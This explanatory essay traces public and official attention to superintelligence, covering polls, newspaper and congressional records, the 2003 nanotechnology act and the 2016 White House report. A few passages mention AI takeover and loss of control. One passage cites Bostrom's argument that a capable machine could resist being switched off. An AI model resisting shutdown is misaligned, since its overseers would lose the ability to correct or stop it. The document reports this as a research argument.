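Suppose people make 1 billion searches in one month, and 1 million of them (0.1 per cent) are for "superintelligence". A year later they make 2 billion searches in a month, and 1.5 million of them (0.075 per cent) are for "superintelligence". The first month scores 100 and the second 75, so the chart shows interest falling by a quarter even though searches for the word rose by half a million.

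The score also depends on which other terms are on the chart. If "ChatGPT" is added and peaks at 5 per cent of all searches, that peak becomes the new 100, and the peak for "superintelligence" drops from 100 to 2. Scores from separate charts are therefore not comparable, and readers cannot tell from a score how many people searched or why. "Singularity" is an especially poor search term to track because students looking up black holes use it too.

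### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Newspapers offer a much longer record. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from the more than three million articles the *New York Times* published from 1986 to 2016. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and fears from a fixed list it expressed. To measure attention, Fast and Horvitz divided the number of articles about AI each year by the total number of articles that year, which corrected for changes in how much the newspaper published.

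The share fell after 1987, at the start of a period of disappointment known as the AI winter, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009, five years before Musk and Hawking gave their warnings. Fast and Horvitz don't claim to know why. They point to progress in neural networks and to a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, in California, where computer scientists had debated whether to limit some AI research. (Horvitz co-chaired the panel that met there.)

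Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, but the fear of losing control of AI became more than three times as common among AI articles as in the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz also included a beneficial and a harmful singularity in their list of hopes and fears, but they do not highlight a trend in either.

The tripling is based on only 231 mentions of losing control of AI, which the workers found across thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if at least one of its three readers marked it as expressing this fear. They checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI. Requiring only one vote found every relevant paragraph in the test, but about a fifth of the paragraphs it counted were irrelevant. Requiring two votes removed these false positives but missed 41 per cent of the relevant paragraphs. False positives could produce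 a tripling by themselves only if they had become much more common over the years, so the rise is probably real, though its exact size is doubtful.

One newspaper's editors don't represent the public, so Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on the discussion site Reddit. Fear of losing control of AI rose there as well. This adds a little evidence about public opinion, but Reddit's users are also an unusual group, and many had surely read the same news.

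Later researchers have looked more at how people talk about AI than at how much they talk about it. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024. They also interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021, before a surge in public interest, and 27 in 2023, after it. They found three ongoing disputes: whether developers design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge as they add computing power, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow it down or speed it up. They also describe a study in which Gilardi and colleagues sorted AI news into four narratives: existential risk, acceleration, immediate risks to society, and a balance of different risks. A rise in the number of AI articles could come from any of these narratives.

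### Mentions in Congress

Word counts in parliamentary records have the same weakness. *The AI Index 2021 Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University, found more than three times as many mentions of AI in the Congressional Record of the 116th Congress (2019–2020) as in that of the 115th. It called the 116th the most AI-focused Congress in history.

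This total counts every mention equally, whether a senator wants money for a robotics laboratory at home or fears extinction, so a long bill that repeats the term forty times adds far more than a senator who uses it once. It also lacks the correction for overall volume that Fast and Horvitz made. The same edition of the index lists the five AI ethics topics that drew the most news attention in 2020, and none was about machines escaping human control. They were a European Commission white paper, Google's dismissal of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, a United Nations ethics committee, the Vatican's plan for AI ethics, and IBM's exit from facial recognition.

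Talk of AI in Congress had multiplied by 2020, before the 2023 jump in the share of Americans who were more worried than excited about AI in daily life. Such talk shows how often officials mention AI, not how much attention the public pays to it.

### Polls on extinction

Pollsters can ask people directly about extinction, which isn't possible with search scores or word counts. In April 2023 YouGov, a British polling firm, asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 per cent said they were very or somewhat concerned. The percentage was the same in a smaller survey later that month.

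Two polls from September 2026 found more people worried. Politico's poll, which Public First conducted online, asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent called the risk "almost certain", 20 per cent "significant" and 26 per cent moderate. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

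| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
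| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The three poll results from 2026, all within four months, range from 27 to 73 per cent. Some of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion, since The Argument's survey came before September's alarm over AI in Washington and the press. But much of it must come from differences in the questions. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten could truthfully answer that extinction is not likely, that the risk is moderate, and that the possibility is a concern. That person would count as unworried in the first poll and worried in the other two.

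People also worry more about human misuse of AI than about machines acting alone. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents. Quinnipiac also found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of the respondents to a Politico poll thought those leaders sincerely believe their warnings that AI could kill everyone, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

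### How the question changes the answer

In its second survey of April 2023, YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without naming a cause, and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked the same people about nine possible causes, 46 per cent were concerned that AI would end the human race and 66 per cent that nuclear weapons would. More people therefore reported concern about each of these two causes than about the end of the human race in general.

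These answers are inconsistent. Anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end humanity also worries about the end of humanity, so the first figure should have been at least 66 per cent. At least 23 per cent of respondents must therefore have said they were unworried or unsure when the pollster named no cause, but worried when it named one. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (both 66 per cent), a pandemic (53 per cent) and climate change (52 per cent).

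The choice of answers matters as well, especially in questions about slowing AI down. Politico in effect offered two positions. Forty-eight per cent chose the view that AI is already "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent chose the view that they should continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. If a hundred people held the views Quinnipiac found, and 18 of the 47 who wanted to slow down chose a pause when that option was removed, support for a pause would rise from 30 to 48 without anybody changing their mind. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, summed up its own poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

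The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, got a stronger result, with just under two-thirds of American adults in favour of an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and nearly three-quarters in favour of slow, heavily regulated development. A campaign group has an interest in such a finding, but neutral pollsters get high figures too. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent said that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a May Economist/YouGov poll in which 71 per cent thought that AI development was moving too fast.

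Loaded wording may affect poll answers less than one would expect. In April 2023 YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57 per cent with no arguments, 61 per cent when the question mentioned an open letter from technology leaders who feared "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60 per cent when it also included the critics' reply. Each version went to only about 330 people, so a gap of six or seven points could have been chance. But the version with the letter alone had drawn 69 per cent support in a larger survey just after the letter came out. The date and the surrounding questions seem to have made more difference than the arguments.

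### What AI company staff expect

Americans expect a lot from AI, but much less than the people who build it. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked the public and its own employees mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39 per cent of US adults and 91 per cent of responding staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but 5 per cent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least four-fifths of their current work by then.

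PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees. The two groups largely agreed on what AI can do today. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. When the researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 5.4 per cent for the public and 17.1 per cent for the employees.

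Anthropic's employees see new models early and use them heavily, which may make them better informed. They also chose to work there and stand to gain if they are right. The survey can't separate these explanations. Even the public's answers imply growth well above the American economy's usual rate, which makes the low priority of AI among voters more striking. Many people expect AI to change the world within a few years but don't rank it among their main political issues.

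### Does attention fall back?

The economist Anthony Downs proposed in *Up and Down with Ecology*, an essay of 1972, that public attention to many social problems follows a cycle. He divided it into five stages:

1. A bad situation exists and specialists know about it, but the public does not.
2. Some event alarms the public, which is confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People learn what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the present arrangement.
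4. They become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. Attention settles at a low level with occasional revivals, but above where it started, and the agencies and programmes set up during the alarm carry on.

*New York Times* coverage of AI has already gone through one long decline, from 1987 to 1995. It is less clear whether attention has fallen since 2014. Fast and Horvitz's data end less than two years after that year's warnings, and they report no decline in that time. Congress then mentioned AI far more in 2019 and 2020 than in the two years before. Neither series measures fear of superhuman machines separately, so that fear could have faded while business news about AI grew.

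The best available evidence for the years after 2023 measures concern, which is only a rough substitute for attention. Our World in Data, a statistics site, notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare because most surveys capture a single moment. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is one of the few that have been asked several times. The share of respondents who were concerned fell from 46 per cent in April 2023 to 43 per cent in November (YouGov 2023), and MarketingProfs reports 36 per cent from a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024. This fall looks like the decline that Downs described.

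Public concern about AI in daily life has not declined. Yearly Pew Research Center surveys show that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about its growing use rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since, most recently in June 2026 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Other pollsters found that attitudes worsened again after 2024. Gallup (2026) found that they cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. In a Quinnipiac poll from March, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*). The figure was 53 per cent in September. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, 57 per cent thought AI's costs outweighed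 its benefits and 34 per cent thought the reverse (The Washington Times, 2026).

Fear of extinction also returned, but not among all voters. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about it rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Politico's poll found a narrower gap, with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 per cent of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap on AI's risks in general, which 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called very serious.

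Concern about extinction fell for at least a year and a half after its 2023 peak, while general worry about AI did not. Downs's model may not fit AI well, because it assumes that the problem stays much the same while the public tires of it. AI systems keep changing, and a new system or accident can return the public to the stage of alarm. Using AI tools doesn't seem to calm people either. In April 2023, 63 per cent of frequent users were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used the tools. Some of that gap may be due to age, since adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65.

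The public may also not have reached Downs's third stage yet. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor, observed that when polls show support for a universal basic income if AI causes mass unemployment, the answer depends on whether people have $15,000 or $50,000 a year in mind. Poll questions about a pause are equally vague. Quinnipiac mentioned slower development and Politico mentioned lost benefits, but neither asked people how much income or how many jobs they would give up.

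## Nanotechnology and the first official uses of the idea, 2000 to 2007

In 2003, Congress passed a nanotechnology act that mentions AI more capable than people, twenty years before YouGov asked Americans whether AI might end the human race. Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 100,000 nanometres wide.) A magazine article and a thriller helped bring the subject before Congress. Staff, members and witnesses left a written record at nearly every step, so we can trace how the idea of AI more capable than people entered the act and examine what effect, if any, it had there.

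### From *Wired* to the Science Committee

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*, a warning prompted by Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy wrote that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". He feared that, combined with advances in computing, they could lead to intelligent robots that copy themselves and are far too small to see. In November 2002 Michael Crichton, who had written *Jurassic Park*, published *Prey*, a novel in which such robots evolve quickly and threaten people and the environment.

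The popular name for the worst case is "grey goo", the material that would remain if runaway nanorobots converted the world into copies of themselves. Engineers considered self-copying machines because a single molecular-scale device is useless, and a product that a person can hold needs trillions of them. If one device builds a second, and both then build more, forty rounds of doubling produce about a trillion devices, and the doubling could continue from there.

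The House Committee on Science held a hearing on the subject on 9 April 2003. The printed record, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), includes the hearing's charter, a briefing paper in which committee staff explained its purpose. The charter describes Joy's article and Crichton's novel *Prey*. Staff noted that many experts considered Joy's forecast better suited to science fiction, but they credited the article with energising a debate and the novel with taking it to a wider public.

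This is good evidence that officials knew of the novel, but not that it led them to hold the hearing. The charter also cites a 2002 review by the National Academy of Sciences, which recommended research on the effects of nanotechnology on society. It names the possible toxicity of tiny particles as one of the more prominent concerns. The committee was considering a bill that its Republican chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, and the Democrat Mike Honda had introduced in February, and this bill already provided for a research programme on societal and ethical concerns. Joy and Crichton may have contributed to that provision, but the Academy's advice would be enough to explain it.

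Several members used the fiction as an example of what serious discussion should exclude. Boehlert mentioned grey goo in his opening remarks, called it "not a fear I share", and worried that the debate itself might turn into goo. Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat, described some of the concerns as science fiction and moved on to the health effects of particles. Nick Smith, a Republican from Michigan, accused campaign groups of blurring the line between legitimate risks and imaginary ones.

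### Kurzweil before Congress

Ray Kurzweil, the first of four witnesses, told the committee that, according to his models, technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, a part 1,000 nanometres wide in 2003 would measure about 32 nanometres in 2023, below the 100 that some definitions set as the upper limit for nanotechnology. He therefore expected most technology to be nanotechnology by the 2020s. In his prepared statement, he also predicted that by then computers would have more capacity than the human brain, researchers would be completing their reconstruction of how the brain works, and people could keep their bodies healthy indefinitely. He expected the twenty-first century to bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the 2003 rate.

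Joy had suggested that researchers give up the most dangerous lines of work. Kurzweil replied that nanotechnology was advancing on hundreds of fronts, so giving it up would mean giving up nearly all technology, which only a totalitarian state could enforce. He argued that a ban would also push the work underground, where it would be more dangerous. He cited computer viruses as a precedent for living with the risk. They also copy themselves, and people once feared they would destroy the networks they spread through, but defences had kept them to a nuisance in an industry with almost no regulation.

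Langdon Winner, a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, objected that computer viruses stay inside computers, whereas new materials would enter bodies and the environment. He wanted developers to test such technologies on a small scale first and to prefer those with reversible effects. Kurzweil had partly anticipated the objection in his written statement, arguing that a deadlier threat would draw a far more serious response. But the defenders of computer networks learned from many attacks that did limited damage. Computer viruses are a poor precedent if the first failure of a new technology is irreversible, because a more serious response would come too late.

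The witnesses also disagreed about whether self-copying machines were possible. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, which promotes and studies advanced nanotechnology, described molecular factories with tiny conveyor belts and robotic arms. She said that in more than twenty years she had found no substantive technical argument against them. Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, replied that most academic researchers saw substantial problems with that vision. Such a machine would need a power source and several working parts, and she doubted that enough pieces would fit at that scale.

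David Wu, a Democrat from Oregon, asked why anyone should expect to build a small self-copying machine when nobody had built a large one. Kurzweil pointed to living cells, which already copy themselves. Peterson answered that at the smallest scale an atom is either in the right place or the wrong one, so parts can be perfect, as large parts never are. Both answers are reasons to think such machines are possible in principle, but neither is a design for one. Kurzweil said the machines were several generations of technology away.

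### "I hope never"

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, was more interested in intelligence than in gray goo. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe" because it had produced nuclear weapons, and compared the arrival of smarter machines to the day Neanderthals met Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. He then asked each witness how many years it would take any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than that of any known human.

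Kurzweil said 26 years (2029), Peterson said 25 to 30 (2028 to 2033), and Colvin said 45 (2048). None of these dates has passed. Winner said, "Actually, I hope never." Peterson was surprised that the question had come up in Congress at all.

Only Winner's answer treated the singularity as a choice. He said that the public would be profoundly distressed to learn that science was working towards a successor to the human species, and he asked why taxpayers should fund it. Kurzweil answered that people would improve themselves instead of being replaced, and mentioned patients with Parkinson's disease who already had brain implants. Their exchange raised the central political question about the singularity, which is who should decide whether it happens. It lasted a few minutes before the next member turned to genetically modified crops.

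The numbers had little evidence behind them. Sherman had told the witnesses to shout out a figure, and to make it long enough that nobody would hold them to it. Of the four, only Kurzweil was known for making such forecasts. In the conference speech *Engineered Intelligence*, Sherman (2007) nevertheless reported a "consensus of experts" at the hearing that a computer would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years. Only two of the four witnesses fit that description. Winner had refused to give a figure, and Colvin, the only working nanotechnology researcher on the panel, had said 45 years. Sherman updated the text in 2013, so some of its wording may date from then.

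Fiction had some part in Sherman's interest. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reported that warnings by scientists and by writers such as Crichton had spurred him to ask such questions. It also quoted him wondering whether people would recognise a 900-pound creature with two brains and six feet as one of them, and whether they would play soccer with it. But the idea he carried forward was closer to Kurzweil's than to Crichton's. At the hearing he cited Kurzweil's published forecast, not Crichton's *Prey*, and asked about superhuman intelligence, whereas the charter had introduced the novel as a story about killer swarms.

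### Five per cent, voted down

On 1 May the committee held its markup, the session in which members amend a bill and decide whether to send it to the full House. Sherman and Chris Bell, a Democrat from Texas, proposed reserving at least 5 per cent of the money for research on societal and ethical implications. The bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years, so 5 per cent would have been about $118 million. They had a precedent in the Human Genome Project, which by Kurzweil's account had spent 3 to 5 per cent of its budgets on such research.

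They also had evidence that inviting such research was not enough. The National Science Foundation, a large funder of American research, had listed societal implications among the subjects it would support in 2001, but it received few proposals and funded none. The Academy's reviewers said this was because social scientists had to either compete with physicists and chemists for the same grants or join a large research centre where their subject was one of six optional extras, and because the foundation's review teams included no social scientists.

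At the April hearing Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican from California, had argued against the idea. He did not want sociology and literature graduates to set goals for engineers, and he expected ethics panels to give a platform to the people who had blocked genetically modified food in Europe. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) describes a spirited argument at the markup over whether to fix an amount at all. A drawback of a fixed share is that an agency must spend it even in years when it receives no good proposals. By the time of the markup, the foundation had also begun to require some new research centres to cover societal implications.

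The committee voted the 5 per cent down. At the same meeting it accepted another amendment from Sherman, which added "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence" to the concerns that the research programme had to address. Both were voice votes, so there is no record of how each member voted. An announcement carried by SpaceNews lists Sherman's successful amendment as one that clarified the bill. It required no spending, so members who objected to spending $118 million could easily accept it.

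The House Committee on Science's official account, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), lists several other amendments on the same theme. The table compares them with the law Congress passed.

| Proposal | Committee vote, 1 May 2003 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Name nonhuman intelligence as a concern (Sherman) | Adopted | Kept, with new wording |
| Reserve 5% of funds for societal research (Sherman and Bell) | Defeated | Absent |
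| Report yearly spending on societal concerns (Sherman and Bell) | Adopted | Kept |
| Study safety rules, including for AI (Sherman) | Adopted | Kept, as a one-time study |
| Study whether molecular manufacturing is possible (Wu) | Adopted | Narrowed to molecular self-assembly |
| Convene panels of ordinary citizens (Johnson) | Defeated | Present, as one option for public input |

Wu's amendment resembles a request by Peterson, who had testified that she wanted neutral physicists to judge whether the molecular factories she described could work. The Act kept a study, but on self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without robotic arms to place them, so the study no longer clearly covered her machines. The committee rejected Eddie Bernice Johnson's proposal for citizens' panels, but the Act mentions them.

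The full House debated the bill on 7 May. Members talked mostly about a market that might reach a trillion dollars and about nanotechnology centres in their own districts (Congressional Record, 2003). Sherman was the exception, telling the House that new levels of intelligence might become people's protector or competitor, or might keep them as pets. He began by promising to prolong his speech until the chairman's next speakers arrived, and when they did, he said he had succeeded in stalling.

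His speech also shows how AI had got into a nanotechnology bill. Sherman defined nanotechnology so broadly that it took in most advanced science, with genetic engineering as "wet" nanotechnology and computer engineering as "dry". The definition was a stretch, but it was useful to him because the bill had the White House's support and was moving fast. In Kingdon's terms, Sherman was a policy entrepreneur who used an open policy window to get as much of his problem into the bill as he could. The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19, according to the National Institutes of Health's legislative summary, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. Members were voting on research spending, so the large majority doesn't show how many of them had noticed the words on nonhuman intelligence or cared about them.

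### What the clause required

President George W. Bush signed the Senate's version, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, on 3 December 2003. The clause on intelligence is now section 7501(b)(10) of title 15, in the United States Code's *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018). It requires the national nanotechnology programme to ensure that societal concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", are "considered" as the technology develops. Congress had substituted this wording for the less exact "nonhuman intelligence".

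The clause describes a level of ability, which is closer to superintelligence than to Good's intelligence explosion. It doesn't use the word "singularity" or claim that machines will improve themselves. It requires the government's own research programme to set up research on societal concerns, make its research centres include activities on them, integrate this work with the laboratory science as far as possible, and hold public discussions. It doesn't forbid anyone to build a machine with that level of ability, require a licence to build one, or set a safety standard.

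An agency could carry out all four duties without studying superhuman AI. It might pay for research on the toxicity of sunscreen, hold a public meeting about privacy, and mention intelligent machines in a single lecture. The spending report that Sherman and Bell secured wouldn't show how much went to AI, because it requires only one figure for all activities under the clause. Reserving 5 per cent would have ensured more research on societal questions, but agencies could still have spent nothing on AI.

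Even the large sums in the Act were only authorisations, which allow Congress to provide money later, up to a set limit. An agency receives funds only when Congress appropriates them in a separate law. The clause on AI specifies no amount, and any amount it specified would still have needed an appropriation.

The most specific duty came from Sherman's amendment on safety. The Act required the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to carry out a one-time study of whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines. Congress listed six topics, including self-copying machines, the enhancement of human intelligence, and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. The study was to form part of the council's first review of the whole programme, due by 10 June 2005. The council's *Statement of Task* for its review committee repeats the list in full, so the instruction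 reached the committee. But the committee had to cover all six topics, complete a feasibility study and review a multibillion-dollar programme, and it could meet those obligations while writing very little about AI.

Nothing in the statute, the assignment or Sherman's later speech suggests that the clause led to a research project on superhuman AI. The speech is the strongest evidence of the three. Sherman gave it four years after his words became law, and in it he cited the 2003 hearing but not the Act. He feared that philosophers, ethicists and society at large would ignore the issue until it was upon them, and he called for the best minds to start work on it "now". Politicians who want more attention for a subject tend to play down what others have done, but Sherman would probably have mentioned a body of research that his own clause had produced.

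Congress amended the Act in January 2017 to have the council's reviews take place every four years instead of every three, but left the words on AI unchanged. The clause formally belongs to the highest of the four levels of political presence, a binding decision, but on superhuman AI it did little more than an official mention does. It may have been most useful to Sherman himself, who had got a committee of Congress to treat the subject as legitimate. In its report, the committee even recommended work on technologies that might create "entities with intelligence surpassing that of the average human today".

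Sherman's own proposals went further than his clause. In the speech he described Good's loop but thought a clever machine need not be dangerous. He distinguished intelligence from ambition, by which he meant a drive to survive and to change the world for that purpose. He observed that his washing machine did not mind when he switched it off, while his pet mouse seemed to care. He had therefore urged DARPA, the American military's research agency, to develop computers that are useful but lack self-awareness, or at least ambition.

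This was a concrete request to a named agency, which most discussion of the singularity lacked. It depended on the assumption that engineers can leave ambition out of a computer. If Bostrom was right that almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to resist being switched off, a computer could come to resemble the mouse without anyone designing it to.

### The singularity as a stage of nanotechnology

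The word itself turned up in a congressional publication in March 2007. The Joint Economic Committee's *Nanotechnology* (2007), a twenty-page study subtitled "The Future is Coming Sooner Than You Think", adopts a timetable by Mihail Roco, who until shortly before had chaired the government's subcommittee on nanotechnology. Roco divided the field into four generations of products, each lasting about five years:

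1. Passive materials, such as transparent sunscreen and stronger tennis rackets (2000 to 2005).
2. Active ones that respond to their surroundings, such as particles that find cancer cells and release a drug (2005 to 2010).
3. Systems of many such devices working together (2010 to 2015).
4. Devices that engineers design molecule by molecule (2015 to 2020).

The study then adds "a possible fifth" stage to Roco's four, under the heading "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)", and cites Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. A reader who skimmed the headings would take a futurist's forecast for the next step in an official's forecast about nanotechnology. The date is also misleading, because Kurzweil expected the singularity in 2045 and the study's own introduction refers to the middle of the century.

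Its explanation of the singularity contains a mathematical mistake. According to the study, every exponential curve eventually reaches a point where the growth rate becomes "almost infinite". But something that doubles every two years grows by about 41 per cent every year, and its curve has no special point. Growth becomes infinite in a finite time only if the doublings come faster and faster, as with Chalmers's machines that double their own speed. The mistake makes the singularity seem mathematically certain if present trends continue. In Good's argument, it depends on whether machines can design better machines, which no one can determine by extending a trend.

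The study does list that condition among three assumptions behind the forecast. The others are that demand and competition keep driving technology forward, and that technology can solve most of today's problems, such as scarcity, illness and environmental damage. It doesn't endorse the forecast, and the next paragraph begins "Whether or not one believes in the Singularity". It then says that daily life changes more slowly than science, a reason for doubt that Kurzweil's critics would recognise. Firms took more than a decade to go from replacing typewriters with computers to reorganising supply chains around the internet.

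The study's cover names one member of the Joint Economic Committee, Jim Saxton of New Jersey, its senior Republican at a time when Democrats held the majority. Bergeson (2007), in *Joint Economic Committee of Congress Releases a New Study on Nanotechnology*, reports that Saxton released it. The study therefore does not prove that the committee as a whole foresaw the singularity. The committee also cannot send bills to either chamber, so even a study that all its members endorsed would have been advisory. According to Bergeson, the study recommended three changes, all of them relevant to products such as sunscreen: labels on products that contain nanotechnology, disclosure of safety tests to the Food and Drug Administration, and better public education about the field.

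## How official statements moved from dismissal to concern, 2016 to 2026

In October 2016 the White House told federal agencies that worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. Seven years later Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, warned of losing control of such machines and announced a government institute to test AI systems. A word search of public records would count both statements equally, so tracking the change requires sorting mentions by how officials respond to the idea.

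An official *dismisses* the idea of a singularity by giving reasons not to act on it, and *cites* it by mentioning it as background without drawing a conclusion. A *warning* presents it as a danger that governments should take seriously. A *commitment* promises a specific response, such as an institute, a budget or a meeting, but is not legally binding. One speech can do several of these.

### The White House in 2016

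The most carefully argued dismissal is *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across federal departments. The council summarised Good's argument correctly and used both of its popular names, "intelligence explosion" and "singularity". It acknowledged that in the worst version people would lose control of their destiny or die out, but gave three reasons why this should hardly affect policy.

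The council agreed with what it saw as the consensus among private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. Existing systems were narrow, meaning that each did one kind of task, such as playing Go or recognising images, and decades of attempts to build general AI by extending them had made little progress. The council also recalled that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, when it actually took forty.

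In a footnote, it also described the mechanism, explosive growth in intelligence, as far from certain and perhaps impossible, because machines might keep improving gradually even after they overtook people. This is close to Sandberg's linear takeover, in which machines still end up ahead of people.

The third reason was about policy, and it applies even if the singularity is likely. The council said that in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. By dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, agencies would learn how to handle worse ones. The government could also fund some research on more advanced AI.

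This is a good argument for measures that are worth taking whether or not the danger is real, such as research on making AI systems reliable, but not for measures that make sense only if it is real, such as a limit on how powerful a system anyone may build. It also works only if governments will have enough time to act once the danger is clear. Suppose a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and enforce, and the first unmistakable signs of general AI appear five years before general AI itself. Governments would then have to start work on the treaty five years before those signs appeared.

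The council's confidence about timing is hard to reconcile with a survey it cited. In its covering letter, the council called it very unlikely that machines would match people's broad intelligence by 2036, twenty years later. But its report also mentioned a survey in which half of the AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 per cent or more. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes this survey. Anyone who accepted both statements would have to believe that most of this chance fell between 2036 and 2040. The council did describe the survey's predictions as highly uncertain.

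The council also wanted the government to watch for signs that general AI was approaching, and it had asked researchers which milestones to look for. Some expected single systems to handle broader and less structured tasks, such as cleaning a house as well as a person does. Others expected one method to replace the separate methods that AI then relied on. A third group named particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned in one area to another. Language models that translate, write software and prove theorems have arguably passed the second milestone and much of the third, but robots are still some way from cleaning a house as well as a person does.

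### What the experts told Washington

The White House had asked the public for comments and received 161 responses. MIRI's selection of these responses shows that the council followed the main professional bodies. Sven Koenig, writing for the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI, complained that the media featured "celebrity non-experts" and reported that most experts thought "superintelligences" and a "technological singularity" were decades away and might never come. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said most AI researchers were sceptical of Bostrom's superintelligence. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

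Those who disagreed were able to make their case. Bostrom's institute proposed four research topics it considered ready to fund. MIRI's Andrew Critch wanted AI researchers to learn from computer security, where people test systems by trying to break them. The bleakest comment came from Boeing's respondent, Manuel Beltran, who saw "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" in general AI.

Barack Obama discussed the subject in a *Wired* interview published the same month. He had told his national security team not to "worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He was more concerned that hostile people might use a specialised algorithm to break into the nuclear launch system. Joi Ito, the head of the MIT Media Lab, said a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years, but he thought it would take a dozen or two breakthroughs. Obama joked that somebody should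 stay close to the power cord. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, reprinted the part of the interview about superintelligence.

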